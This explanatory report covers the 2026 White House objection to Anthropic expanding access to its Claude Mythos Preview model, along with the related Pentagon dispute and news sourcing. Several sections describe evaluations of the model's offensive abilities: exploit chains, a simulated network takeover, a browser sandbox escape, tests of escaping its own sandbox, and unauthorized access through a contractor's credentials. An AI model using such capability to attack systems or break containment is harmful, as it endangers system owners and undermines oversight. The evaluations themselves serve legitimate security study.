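# The White House block on wider access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026

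## Mythos, Project Glasswing and Anthropic's standing in Washington before the objection

According to press reports, White House officials told Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, in late April 2026 that they opposed its plan to give about 70 more organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that finds weaknesses in software and works out how to attack them. Anthropic held off, although nobody has identified a law or published procedure that required it to. In May, commentators began to call the episode an improvised federal veto over AI releases. The block ended on 2 June, when *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced about 150 new participants.

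When the objection came, Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon, which had declared it a security risk. It was also holding friendly talks with the White House about letting federal agencies use Mythos.

### The model, and why Anthropic withheld it

Mythos is a frontier model. *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, defines frontier models as the most advanced foundation models, which are general-purpose systems trained in advance on large datasets and suited to many applications. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests done for Anthropic, attributes the model's skill at attacking software to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not to any attempt by the company to build a hacking tool. It says the same gains made the model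 better at repairing software.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method or program that uses one to break into or damage a system. Many vulnerabilities never become exploits. Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to build a functioning exploit from it. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos also found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, and chained them into an exploit that let an ordinary user of a machine take complete control of it.

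Anthropic worried most about this ability to assemble complete attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) called it one of the main reasons for the restricted rollout.

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. It was the company's first such review. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's tests and risks, explains that the skills that help defenders find security flaws also help attackers, so a broad release could speed up attacks, while a limited release would give the owners of important software time to start fixing flaws before similar models became common.

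According to a footnote in the same document, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction. Anthropic had imposed it at its own discretion and was free to loosen it.

Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, that some people in the industry suspected a marketing ploy. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar and a regular critic of Anthropic, accused the company of a habit of scaring people but said this warning was "more on the real side". Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, played down how unusual the model was and expected other companies to have similar systems within months.

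### How Project Glasswing worked

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives organizations it has chosen access to Mythos so that they can find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to "over 40" other organizations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure, but its announcement did not list them.

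The 11 launch partners and the additional group of a little over 40 make a little over 50 members in total. Anthropic later wrote of "roughly 50 initial partners", and The Decoder, a technology news site, put the number with access at about 50 in April. Accounts that give "over 40" as the whole membership have most likely counted only the additional group.

Members could use the model only for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic expected them to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test compiled programs without seeing the source, and attack their own systems to find ways an intruder might get in. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to cover the work. After this preview period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short chunk of text). Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security, with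 $2.5 million going to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Partners would share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic used automated classifiers to monitor Glasswing for three kinds of activity: clearly prohibited work such as writing computer worms, high-risk work such as developing exploits, and everyday work such as looking for vulnerabilities, which could still help attackers. The classifiers did not block anything, because legitimate defenders need to do much of what attackers do. Anthropic planned to block the worst uses in a general release. Glasswing therefore relied mainly on vetting its members to prevent misuse, with monitoring as a backup, which made adding members a security decision no matter who made it.

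The US government had no formal part in that decision. Anthropic wrote that it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive capabilities, and that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the right organization for such work. These discussions were not requests for permission. In April 2026 no federal law required a developer to obtain approval before releasing an AI model, whether to the public or to a selected group, and no agency had a published procedure for granting or refusing it.

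The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested frontier models under voluntary agreements, so developers could decline a test without breaking any rule. Anthropic gave Mythos to outside testers, including "government organizations" that the system card does not name, and considered their results in its own risk assessment.

### The break with the Pentagon

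Anthropic worked closely with the US military before their dispute. In June 2024 it said it was the first company to deploy frontier models on classified government networks. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War, awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Until shortly before the dispute, Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

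Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who decides what the military may do with a model it has bought. A later congressional research report, covered by MeriTalk, dates the start of the dispute to late December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reporting that Anthropic had asked how the Defense Department was using Claude, and that the question left officials worried the company might try to limit uses it disliked. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior staff in a memo that the department must use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, according to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept use for "all lawful purposes".

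Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policies for the Pentagon, except on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both exceptions on 26 February in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that a powerful model could assemble those scattered records into a picture of any person's life. He did not rule out fully autonomous weapons permanently, but argued that current models were too unreliable to power them, and said the Pentagon had not taken up an offer of joint research to improve reliability.

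The Pentagon answered that the two categories were vague and that it needed assurance in advance, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. There was also a practical worry, because Anthropic's limits were both in its contract terms and in safeguards built into the model, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), and the military relied on the company for regular updates. The appeals court thought this serious enough to ask both sides whether Anthropic could affect how its models worked after delivery.

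Officials had threatened to drop Anthropic from the department's systems and to designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products endanger national security. They had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove the safeguards. Amodei replied that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

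In a social media post on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with it. Neither post cited legal authority, according to *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*, by the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026). The formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* says it covered Claude only where customers used it directly in Pentagon contracts. Even so, no American company had received such a designation before, and none had since as of September 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

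Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. The Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) blocked one designation on 26 March, along with Trump's order to the agencies. The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while the case continued, without deciding whether that designation was lawful.

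Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that the April order was not an appeal from the California ruling, since the two courts were dealing with separate designations. The Congressional Research Service wrongly wrote that the April order undid the California ruling. Anthropic therefore entered mid-April shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to do business with the rest of the government.

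### Mythos reopens the conversation

The appeals court ruled one day after Anthropic announced Mythos, and by then other parts of the government had a reason to want to work with the company again. The Energy and Treasury departments help protect the electric grid and the financial system, and they could use Mythos to find weaknesses in both. Agencies asked the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, whether they could use the model. The office replied that it was looking into the question.

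On 16 April Axios quoted an anonymous administration official who said Anthropic was making progress with the White House but not with the Pentagon. A second anonymous official was more critical, accusing Anthropic of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos to win friends in the government, but conceded that it was working. Their remarks are decent evidence of a split inside the administration, but don't show how many people were on each side.

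The next day Amodei met Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at the White House. Before the meeting, an unnamed White House official told Boak and O'Brien that any new technology the federal government might use would need a period of technical evaluation. This requirement applied to the government's own use and did not address whom else Anthropic might supply. Afterwards the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026), and Anthropic's statement was similarly warm. The stated topics were collaboration and the balance between innovation and safety.

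At the end of April, most public signs still pointed toward reconciliation. On 29 April Axios reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply-chain-risk designation and adopt new Anthropic models, including Mythos. One source called it a way to "save face". White House staff were meeting companies that week to discuss the draft and how best to deploy Mythos, which the National Security Agency was already using. The White House said that talk of any policy the president had not announced was speculation, and key figures at the Pentagon held to their position.

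The main dates up to that point:

- **July 2025:** The Pentagon awards AI contracts to Anthropic and three competitors.
- **9 January 2026:** Hegseth's memo calls for models free of usage limits on lawful military applications.
- **24 February:** Anthropic's staff begin using an early version of Mythos.
- **26–27 February:** Amodei refuses the Pentagon's terms; Trump and Hegseth move against the company.
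- **4 March:** Anthropic receives the formal designation letter.
- **9 March:** Anthropic files its two lawsuits.
- **26 March:** The California court blocks Trump's order and one of the designations.
- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Mythos and Project Glasswing.
- **8 April:** The D.C. Circuit leaves the other designation in force.
- **17 April:** Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent.
- **29 April:** Axios reports on the White House's draft plan to bring Anthropic back.

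## What the White House told Anthropic, and how it is known

The Wall Street Journal first reported the White House's objection on Wednesday 29 April, the same day that Axios reported a draft White House plan to bring Anthropic back into government work. The Hindustan Times also ran the Journal's article, by Robert McMillan and Amrith Ramkumar, in full as *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. An administration official confirmed the objection to Bloomberg that night. As far as is publicly known, no official has since described it on the record, and nobody has published a letter, memo or email from April that contains it. The Journal and Bloomberg reports are still the main evidence for what the White House told Anthropic.

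### The reports of 29 April

The Journal relied on "people familiar with the matter", a phrase that can cover people in the government, at the company or outside both. They said Anthropic had recently proposed letting roughly 70 more companies and organizations use Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120, and that administration officials had told the company they opposed the move because of security concerns.

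Only one of the Journal's sources mentioned computing power, saying that some White House officials worried Anthropic did not have enough of it to serve that many more organizations without hampering the government's own use of Mythos. The Journal did not report that anyone had raised this worry with Anthropic. The company may have heard only the security reason in private and learned of the other one from the newspaper.

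Lowenkron and Anderson (2026) reported Bloomberg's confirmation in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*. A single administration official, who asked for anonymity to discuss private conversations, said members of the administration had told Anthropic that they disagreed with its plan to give access to roughly 70 companies and organizations. Lowenkron and Anderson did not attribute a reason for the objection to this official, and they credited the worry about computing to the Journal.

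Bloomberg's source was inside the administration, which the Journal's sources may not have been, so the story did not come only from Anthropic's side. The two reports may not be independent, since the same official could have spoken to both newsrooms.

Many other outlets ran the news within a day or two, mostly without new sources, so the number of headlines is a poor measure of how well supported the story was. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) attributed the objection to the Journal, and The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cited Bloomberg and the Journal.

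### What the two sides said in public

On the first night, a White House official whom the Journal did not name said the administration was balancing innovation and security while working with the private sector to make sure AI models were rolled out safely. The statement neither confirmed nor denied the objection. The White House did not immediately respond to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment.

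Anthropic replied on 1 May through a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. The company said that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was in "collaborative conversations with the government on bringing additional parties in", and it thanked the administration for its continued partnership.

The statement is the best on-record evidence about the episode, because it confirms that Anthropic was discussing new Mythos users with the government. Anthropic denied only the computing problem. It did not dispute that officials had objected, and in the parts Axios printed, it did not say that it had paused the expansion or needed anyone's consent to go ahead. Anthropic may have concentrated on compute because Axios had summarized the Journal's story as being about a lack of compute, leaving out the security concerns that more of the Journal's sources had described.

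On 6 May, Wiles, the White House chief of staff, posted on X about the administration's approach to AI. She promised an effort that would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy" to deploy powerful technologies safely. The passage the Journal quoted does not mention Anthropic or the 70 organizations.

By 21 May, Bloomberg was giving security as the reason for the objection in its own voice, in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Set to Sign AI Cybersecurity Directive as Soon as Thursday* (2026), but it did not identify a source for that sentence. The support for each part of the story is as follows:

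| Claim | Original source | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 organizations already had access | The Journal, with no source given | Anthropic later wrote of "roughly 50 initial partners" |
| Anthropic proposed adding about 70 | Unnamed people, to the Journal | An unnamed official, to Lowenkron and Anderson |
| The total would have been about 120 | Unnamed people, to the Journal | No separate confirmation, but it follows from the other two figures |
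| Officials told Anthropic they opposed the plan | Unnamed people, to the Journal | An unnamed official, to Lowenkron and Anderson |
| They objected on security grounds | Unnamed people, to the Journal | Repeated by Bloomberg Government without a stated source |
| Some officials worried about compute | One unnamed person, to the Journal | No confirmation; Anthropic told Axios that compute was not a constraint |

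The central claim is that officials told Anthropic they opposed adding about 70 organizations. It is well supported for a claim that rests on anonymous sources. The administration's reasons are less certain, especially the one about computing.

### "Opposes", "rejected", "blocked" and "ordered"

The first two reports, in the Journal and Bloomberg, said the White House "opposes" the plan, which leaves open whether Anthropic could have gone ahead anyway. The Journal used stronger language in one later sentence, describing a White House move to "rebuff the request" from Anthropic.

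Outlets that rewrote the story often chose stronger words. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* cited the Journal as reporting that the White House had "rejected" the plan. The Next Web kept "opposes" in its headline, but wrote near the end of its article that Anthropic was "now blocked from expanding access". Marcus Rowe, a technology blogger, went furthest, writing in *White House Pushes Back on Anthropic Mythos* that the White House had "officially told" Anthropic it could not give more people access. They all worked from the reports of 29 April, so the stronger verbs probably reflect rewriting rather than new information.

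The Journal's wording became softer. On 7 May it published a longer account of the administration's response to Mythos, which Mint also ran as *How Anthropic’s mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. It reported that officials "have asked Anthropic to hold off" on the expansion. Gokmen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos throws White House AI strategy into ‘chaos’*, summarized this for the Turkish news agency Anadolu as a request to pause. Ramkumar shared the byline on both Journal articles, so at least one reporter who knew the original sourcing was willing to call the objection a request. Two weeks later Bloomberg used stronger wording, writing that officials had "rejected" the plan.

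These descriptions can all be true of the same conversation. If officials said they opposed the plan and asked Anthropic to wait, and Anthropic waited, a reporter could fairly write that the officials had rejected it. "Blocked" fairly describes the result, but it is a more doubtful description of what officials said, because it suggests that they claimed the power to stop Anthropic, and none of the sources reported that.

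"Ordered" has the least support. None of these news reports used it for the April objection. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) used "order" in June, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which imposed export controls, or legal limits on sending technology to foreign countries or people. Anthropic publicly described the letter's terms, and a US official confirmed that the department had sent it. The April objection has no known text, signature or legal basis, so the reporting does not support commentary that calls it an order.

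The government also had no approval system under which to issue such an order. In early May the White House was still only considering a formal federal role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, which drew on New York Times reporting. Some officials wanted the government to get models first, but without the power to block their release. White House officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans the same week the objection became public.

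Press coverage of Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing offers weak further evidence that the company did not regard the April objection as a formal government action. *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, an October Reuters report carried by Mint, describes the prospectus's examples of government actions that could hurt the company's business. It lists President Trump's February instruction to federal agencies, the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation and the June export restrictions, but not the April objection. Reuters was summarizing a long filing and may have left the objection out, or Anthropic may have thought a delay of about five weeks too minor to mention.

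### The numbers 50, 70 and 120

The Journal reported that about 50 organizations had access and that Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70, which would have brought the total to about 120. The figure of about 50 matches Anthropic's own count of its initial partners.

Rowe wrongly wrote that Anthropic wanted to expand access from "roughly 40 organizations to around 70", and possibly up to 120. He left out the launch partners and mistook the number of organizations to be added for the new total. By his first two figures, Anthropic would have added only about 30 organizations, less than half the number it proposed.

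The figure of 40 was still in use in May. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reported that "some 40 companies" had access, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan, although those four were launch partners. On 21 May, Bloomberg Government wrote more vaguely that a "handful" of large technology and Wall Street companies had access.

The Star reported that the White House opposed expanding access "to 120 companies". That is roughly the right total, but a reader could easily take it to mean 120 additional companies. It also leaves out members that were not companies, such as the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit. The Journal and Bloomberg both wrote of "companies and organizations".

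Nobody has published the names of the 70. The Journal reported on 7 May that the organizations waiting for access manage critical digital infrastructure, which suggests they were similar to the existing members.

### Who decided, when and in what form

Neither of the first reports identified the officials who objected. The Journal called them "administration officials" and Bloomberg called them members of Trump's administration.

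Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, is the most likely person to have led the objection. He heads the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, and on 21 April Axios named him among the officials negotiating wider access to Mythos for civilian agencies. On 7 May the Journal reported that the White House had chosen him to lead its response to the model, and that his moves to control access had frustrated other officials who wanted more say. Those moves came at about the time of the objection, but the Journal did not report that he had made the decision on the 70 organizations or delivered it to Anthropic.

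The other candidates are less likely. Wiles and Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had met Amodei on 17 April, were both helping to repair relations with the company, though Bessent may have shared the security concerns, since he had been warning bank executives about Mythos. Lutnick can probably be ruled out, because The Washington Post reported in June that he had been largely sidelined from the debate over Mythos until the government turned to export controls, which his department issues (the article also ran in The Spokesman-Review as *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*). No report says that Trump took part in the April decision.

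It is also possible that no single person decided. Bessent and Cairncross disagreed over the response to Mythos, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). By June, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. The Journal's first article describes another sign of poor coordination. The administration had been bringing in an Anthropic researcher, Collin Burns, to run a government office that evaluates AI models, then abruptly hired someone else. One of the Journal's sources said top White House officials had not been told about the plan to hire Burns. So "the White House opposes" may have meant that one office objected and nobody senior had overruled it.

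The date of the objection is uncertain too. The Next Web referred to "Wednesday's objection", but Wednesday 29 April was the day the news came out. The Journal wrote that Anthropic had "recently" proposed the expansion and that officials had already replied. The exchange therefore happened by 29 April, and very probably after Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April.

Anthropic had several chances to raise its plan in those three weeks. Axios reported that the meeting on 17 April covered the company's "wider plans and security practices" as well as government use of Mythos. Vice President JD Vance also held a call in April with Amodei and other technology executives, which Cairncross and Bessent joined. Vance warned them that the new models could expose small-town banks, hospitals and water plants to attacks that local governments could not handle. Neither account mentions the 70 organizations.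 Late April is a reasonable estimate of when the White House objected, based mainly on when the reports appeared.

Bloomberg's source asked for anonymity to discuss "private conversations", which suggests that officials objected by speaking to Anthropic, in a meeting or by phone, though they could have followed up in writing. The Journal reported that the objection came during continuing discussions between the two sides about the model's risks, which had also become a way to repair the relationship. Officials could have made their opposition clear in those discussions without putting it in writing.

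### Whether officials judged the 70 one by one, and whether Anthropic asked permission

The April reports describe opposition to the expansion as a whole. Neither mentions officials objecting to a particular organization, approving some and refusing others, or having a list of names. The concern about computing would have depended on the number of users, regardless of who they were. The security concern could have been about specific organizations or about the greater chance of a leak as more of them got access, and no source has said which.

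One of the two unnamed White House officials who spoke to the Washington Post said the administration later reviewed and approved a list from Anthropic of 111 organizations due to receive Mythos. The Post's mid-June article placed this "several weeks ago", so it most likely happened in May, after the objection. The official did not explain how the 111 related to the 70 in Anthropic's April proposal. If all 111 were new recipients, the plan had grown considerably.

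The phrase "signed off" indicates that by May at least one official thought of the government's role as approval. It is less clear whether Anthropic was asking for permission in April. The Journal wrote that Anthropic had a "plan", had "proposed" the expansion and had made a "request", and only "request" clearly implies asking. All three were the reporters' own words, so they can't show how Anthropic presented the matter.

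In June a source close to Anthropic said the company had always worked closely with the government on expanding access to Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). That could mean Anthropic asked permission, or that it told officials about a plan and listened to their concerns. Most plausibly, Anthropic raised the expansion in talks that were already under way and didn't settle whether it was asking or informing, which no rule required it to do.

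Anthropic's later behavior also suggests it did not think it needed approval for every new user. Officials cited by the Post said that after the review of the 111 names, the company disclosed that roughly 50 more organizations already had access, then took days to identify them. A person close to Anthropic disputed part of this account, saying the company had not withheld the name of a partner with access to Mythos and had shared it with national security partners.

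## The security reason: what Mythos could do and who might misuse it

The Journal's sources said White House officials opposed the expansion because of security concerns, but didn't say what those concerns were. Officials were probably worried that Mythos could do serious damage if misused, and that people who would misuse it were more likely to get access through 120 organizations than through 50. They may have had private evidence for this, since Anthropic had been discussing the model's abilities with them and the National Security Agency was already using it. The public evidence that Mythos could do serious damage is stronger than the public evidence that adding organizations would make misuse more likely.

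### Thousands of flaws and 198 human checks

When it launched Mythos, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Its researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked Mythos to find a security flaw, and let it read the code, run the program and test its guesses. They pointed each copy of the model at a different file so the copies would not all find the same flaw. Another copy then reviewed the reports and filtered out flaws that were real but trivial.

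Most of the thousands of flaws Mythos reported had been assessed only by the model itself. According to Carlini and colleagues, professional contractors had reviewed 198 of the reports by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with Mythos's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. If that accuracy held for the rest, Carlini and colleagues wrote, Anthropic had over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

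That is a good record, but the 198 were probably not a random sample, because Anthropic sent its most severe findings to human reviewers. Outsiders could check very little in April, because software owners had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic would not describe the others while attackers could still use them. For some of these, it published cryptographic fingerprints, which would let anyone confirm later that Anthropic had held a particular document in April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that a fingerprint does not show that the document is correct.

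Finding a flaw in every major operating system also doesn't mean Mythos could break into every one. For example, it found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the kind of software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not produce a working exploit for it.

The firmest public support for the model's skill at finding flaws came from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. On 21 April, Mozilla said it had used Mythos to identify and patch 271 vulnerabilities in the browser (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, Fortune). Mozilla had to fix the code itself, so it had little reason to count false alarms. The total does not show how many of the 271 an attacker could have used, or how many an older model would have found with the same effort. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, its next-best model, and all of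 them were real.

### From finding flaws to using them

An attacker needs a working exploit, and Anthropic's most striking evidence that Mythos was better at building them came from a test on Firefox 147, an old version of the browser. According to Anthropic's system card, the test used 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in that version, caused by flaws Mozilla had already fixed in the next one. The model being tested made five attempts from each group, 250 in all, and had to turn a crash into an exploit that read a secret and copied it elsewhere. It earned full marks for running code of its own choosing and half marks for partial control.

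Mythos received full marks 181 times and half marks 29 times. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts.

The test was easier than a real attack. It used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that stops a hostile web page from reaching the rest of the computer, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's machine. Almost every successful attempt also relied on the same two flaws. Anthropic ran the test again without them, and *Firefox 147*, a web page that tabulates the system card's charts, gives the results:

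| Model | Full success, all flaws | Full success, two flaws removed | Full or partial success, all flaws | Full or partial success, two flaws removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 4.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | About 0% | 15.2% | 7.6% |

The 181 successes therefore mostly measure how reliably Mythos recognized and used the two best openings, which is a much narrower result than 181 different exploits. Across both versions of the test, Anthropic counted four distinct flaws that Mythos could fully exploit, compared with one for Opus 4.6. Mythos's reliability is still valuable to an attacker, who needs only one way in.

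Other tests used current software. Anthropic regularly runs its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and grades the worst crash they cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once, while Mythos reached the top level, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. Carlini and colleagues also described an exploit in which Mythos combined four flaws to escape a browser's sandbox, although the details were still secret.

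Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. This suggests that a would-be attacker no longer needs years of training to misuse the model. The report is anecdotal, though, and they did not say how often such requests failed.

Mythos could also exploit flaws that software makers had already announced and fixed, which stay dangerous until users install the update. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) described tests in which Mythos produced exploits in hours instead of weeks. The flaws, in Firefox and the core of Windows, became public in January and February, after the models' training data ended. That research appeared on 8 June, after the White House had dropped its objection, but Carlini and colleagues had described the same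 ability in April. It matters for the security argument because an attacker with Mythos would not have to discover a flaw and could instead target hospitals or town governments that were slow to update.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The best independent evidence is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. The institute first gave Mythos self-contained puzzles in which the model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

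The institute then tested models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 linked steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimated it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

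The institute had given Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. The simulation had no human defenders, and Mythos was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone had given it a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office-computing part, so the failure shows little about its ability to attack industrial controls.

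Anthropic's system card also reports tests by unnamed outside testers, in which Mythos found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

These findings fit the worry Vice President Vance had raised with technology executives in April about small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. They give less support to the fear that anyone with Mythos could break into a major bank or a well-run government network.

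### What the sceptics got right

Bruce Schneier, a widely read writer on computer security, was an early critic. He called the launch "very much a PR play by Anthropic" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* on 13 April, but he accepted that the new models could write effective exploits without human help. In May he argued in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that other models were comparable and that withholding Mythos suited a company that could not afford to run it for everyone. He still called the underlying danger real.

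Schneier (2026) was harsher on 8 June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding its data. Chris Drake, a reader, replied that Schneier could not call the claim false without seeing the same data. Drake had a point, but Anthropic was making the claim and so had the burden of supporting it.

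Schneier relied partly on tests by AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws and so competes with Mythos. Stanislav Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, extracted the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models spotted a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. One of them cost $0.11 per million tokens, less than a hundredth of the price of Mythos. The models differed sharply on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. One reconstructed the whole problem, and another declared the code secure.

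Critics replied that AISLE had already done the hardest part by choosing the code. In an online discussion titled *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compared the small models' task to telling a needle from a single straw, when the real task is to find the needle in a haystack. A reader also gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then published results from testing six models three times each on the repaired code. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model reported a flaw that was no longer there. Programmers who received such reports would waste most of their time on false alarms.

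AISLE answered the haystack objection with a tool that scans whole codebases. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the tool repeatedly detected the same FreeBSD flaw using very small models, and that it also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. In a separate post, AISLE said it had made as many FreeBSD discoveries as Mythos. So a well-designed system built on cheap models can find at least some of what Mythos found, and Anthropic's announcement probably exaggerated how much finding flaws depended on its model.

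AISLE had much less evidence on exploits. Fort acknowledged that the tests did not show open models could find and weaponize the FreeBSD flaw from start to finish. None of the models found the method Mythos had used to get around the main obstacle, and Fort had not tested the alternatives they proposed. The White House's security concern was presumably about attacks, so AISLE's results do not rebut most of it.

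Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thought there should be "zero skepticism" that a step change had happened, in a passage that a reader quoted under Schneier's May essay. Mowshowitz rejected the objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could have done much of the same job with equally good supporting software and a similar budget, saying it would have fallen well short of Mythos but would still have sped up earlier efforts, probably by a lot. GPT-5.5 matters for the White House's position even if it is weaker, because it was already on the market.

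### The outsiders who gained access on launch day

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so there is better evidence for it than for the White House's objection.

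One member of the forum worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic. The group used that person's credentials and guessed where Anthropic was hosting the model, helped by information leaked earlier from Mercor, an AI training startup. They used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

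Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's systems. It had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. No findings from the investigation are publicly known.

The objection became public eight days later. Lowenkron and Anderson linked the two events, writing that the breach had "underscored" the risk, but they did not attribute the link to their administration source. Officials almost certainly saw news of the breach, and it may well have hardened their position.

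The breach is weak evidence for limiting the number of members. The outsiders got in through an Anthropic contractor when Glasswing had only its original members, so turning away 70 more organizations would not have kept them out, though tighter control of contractors might have. The breach would have justified asking Anthropic to find out what had gone wrong before adding anyone, but no source reports that officials made that request.

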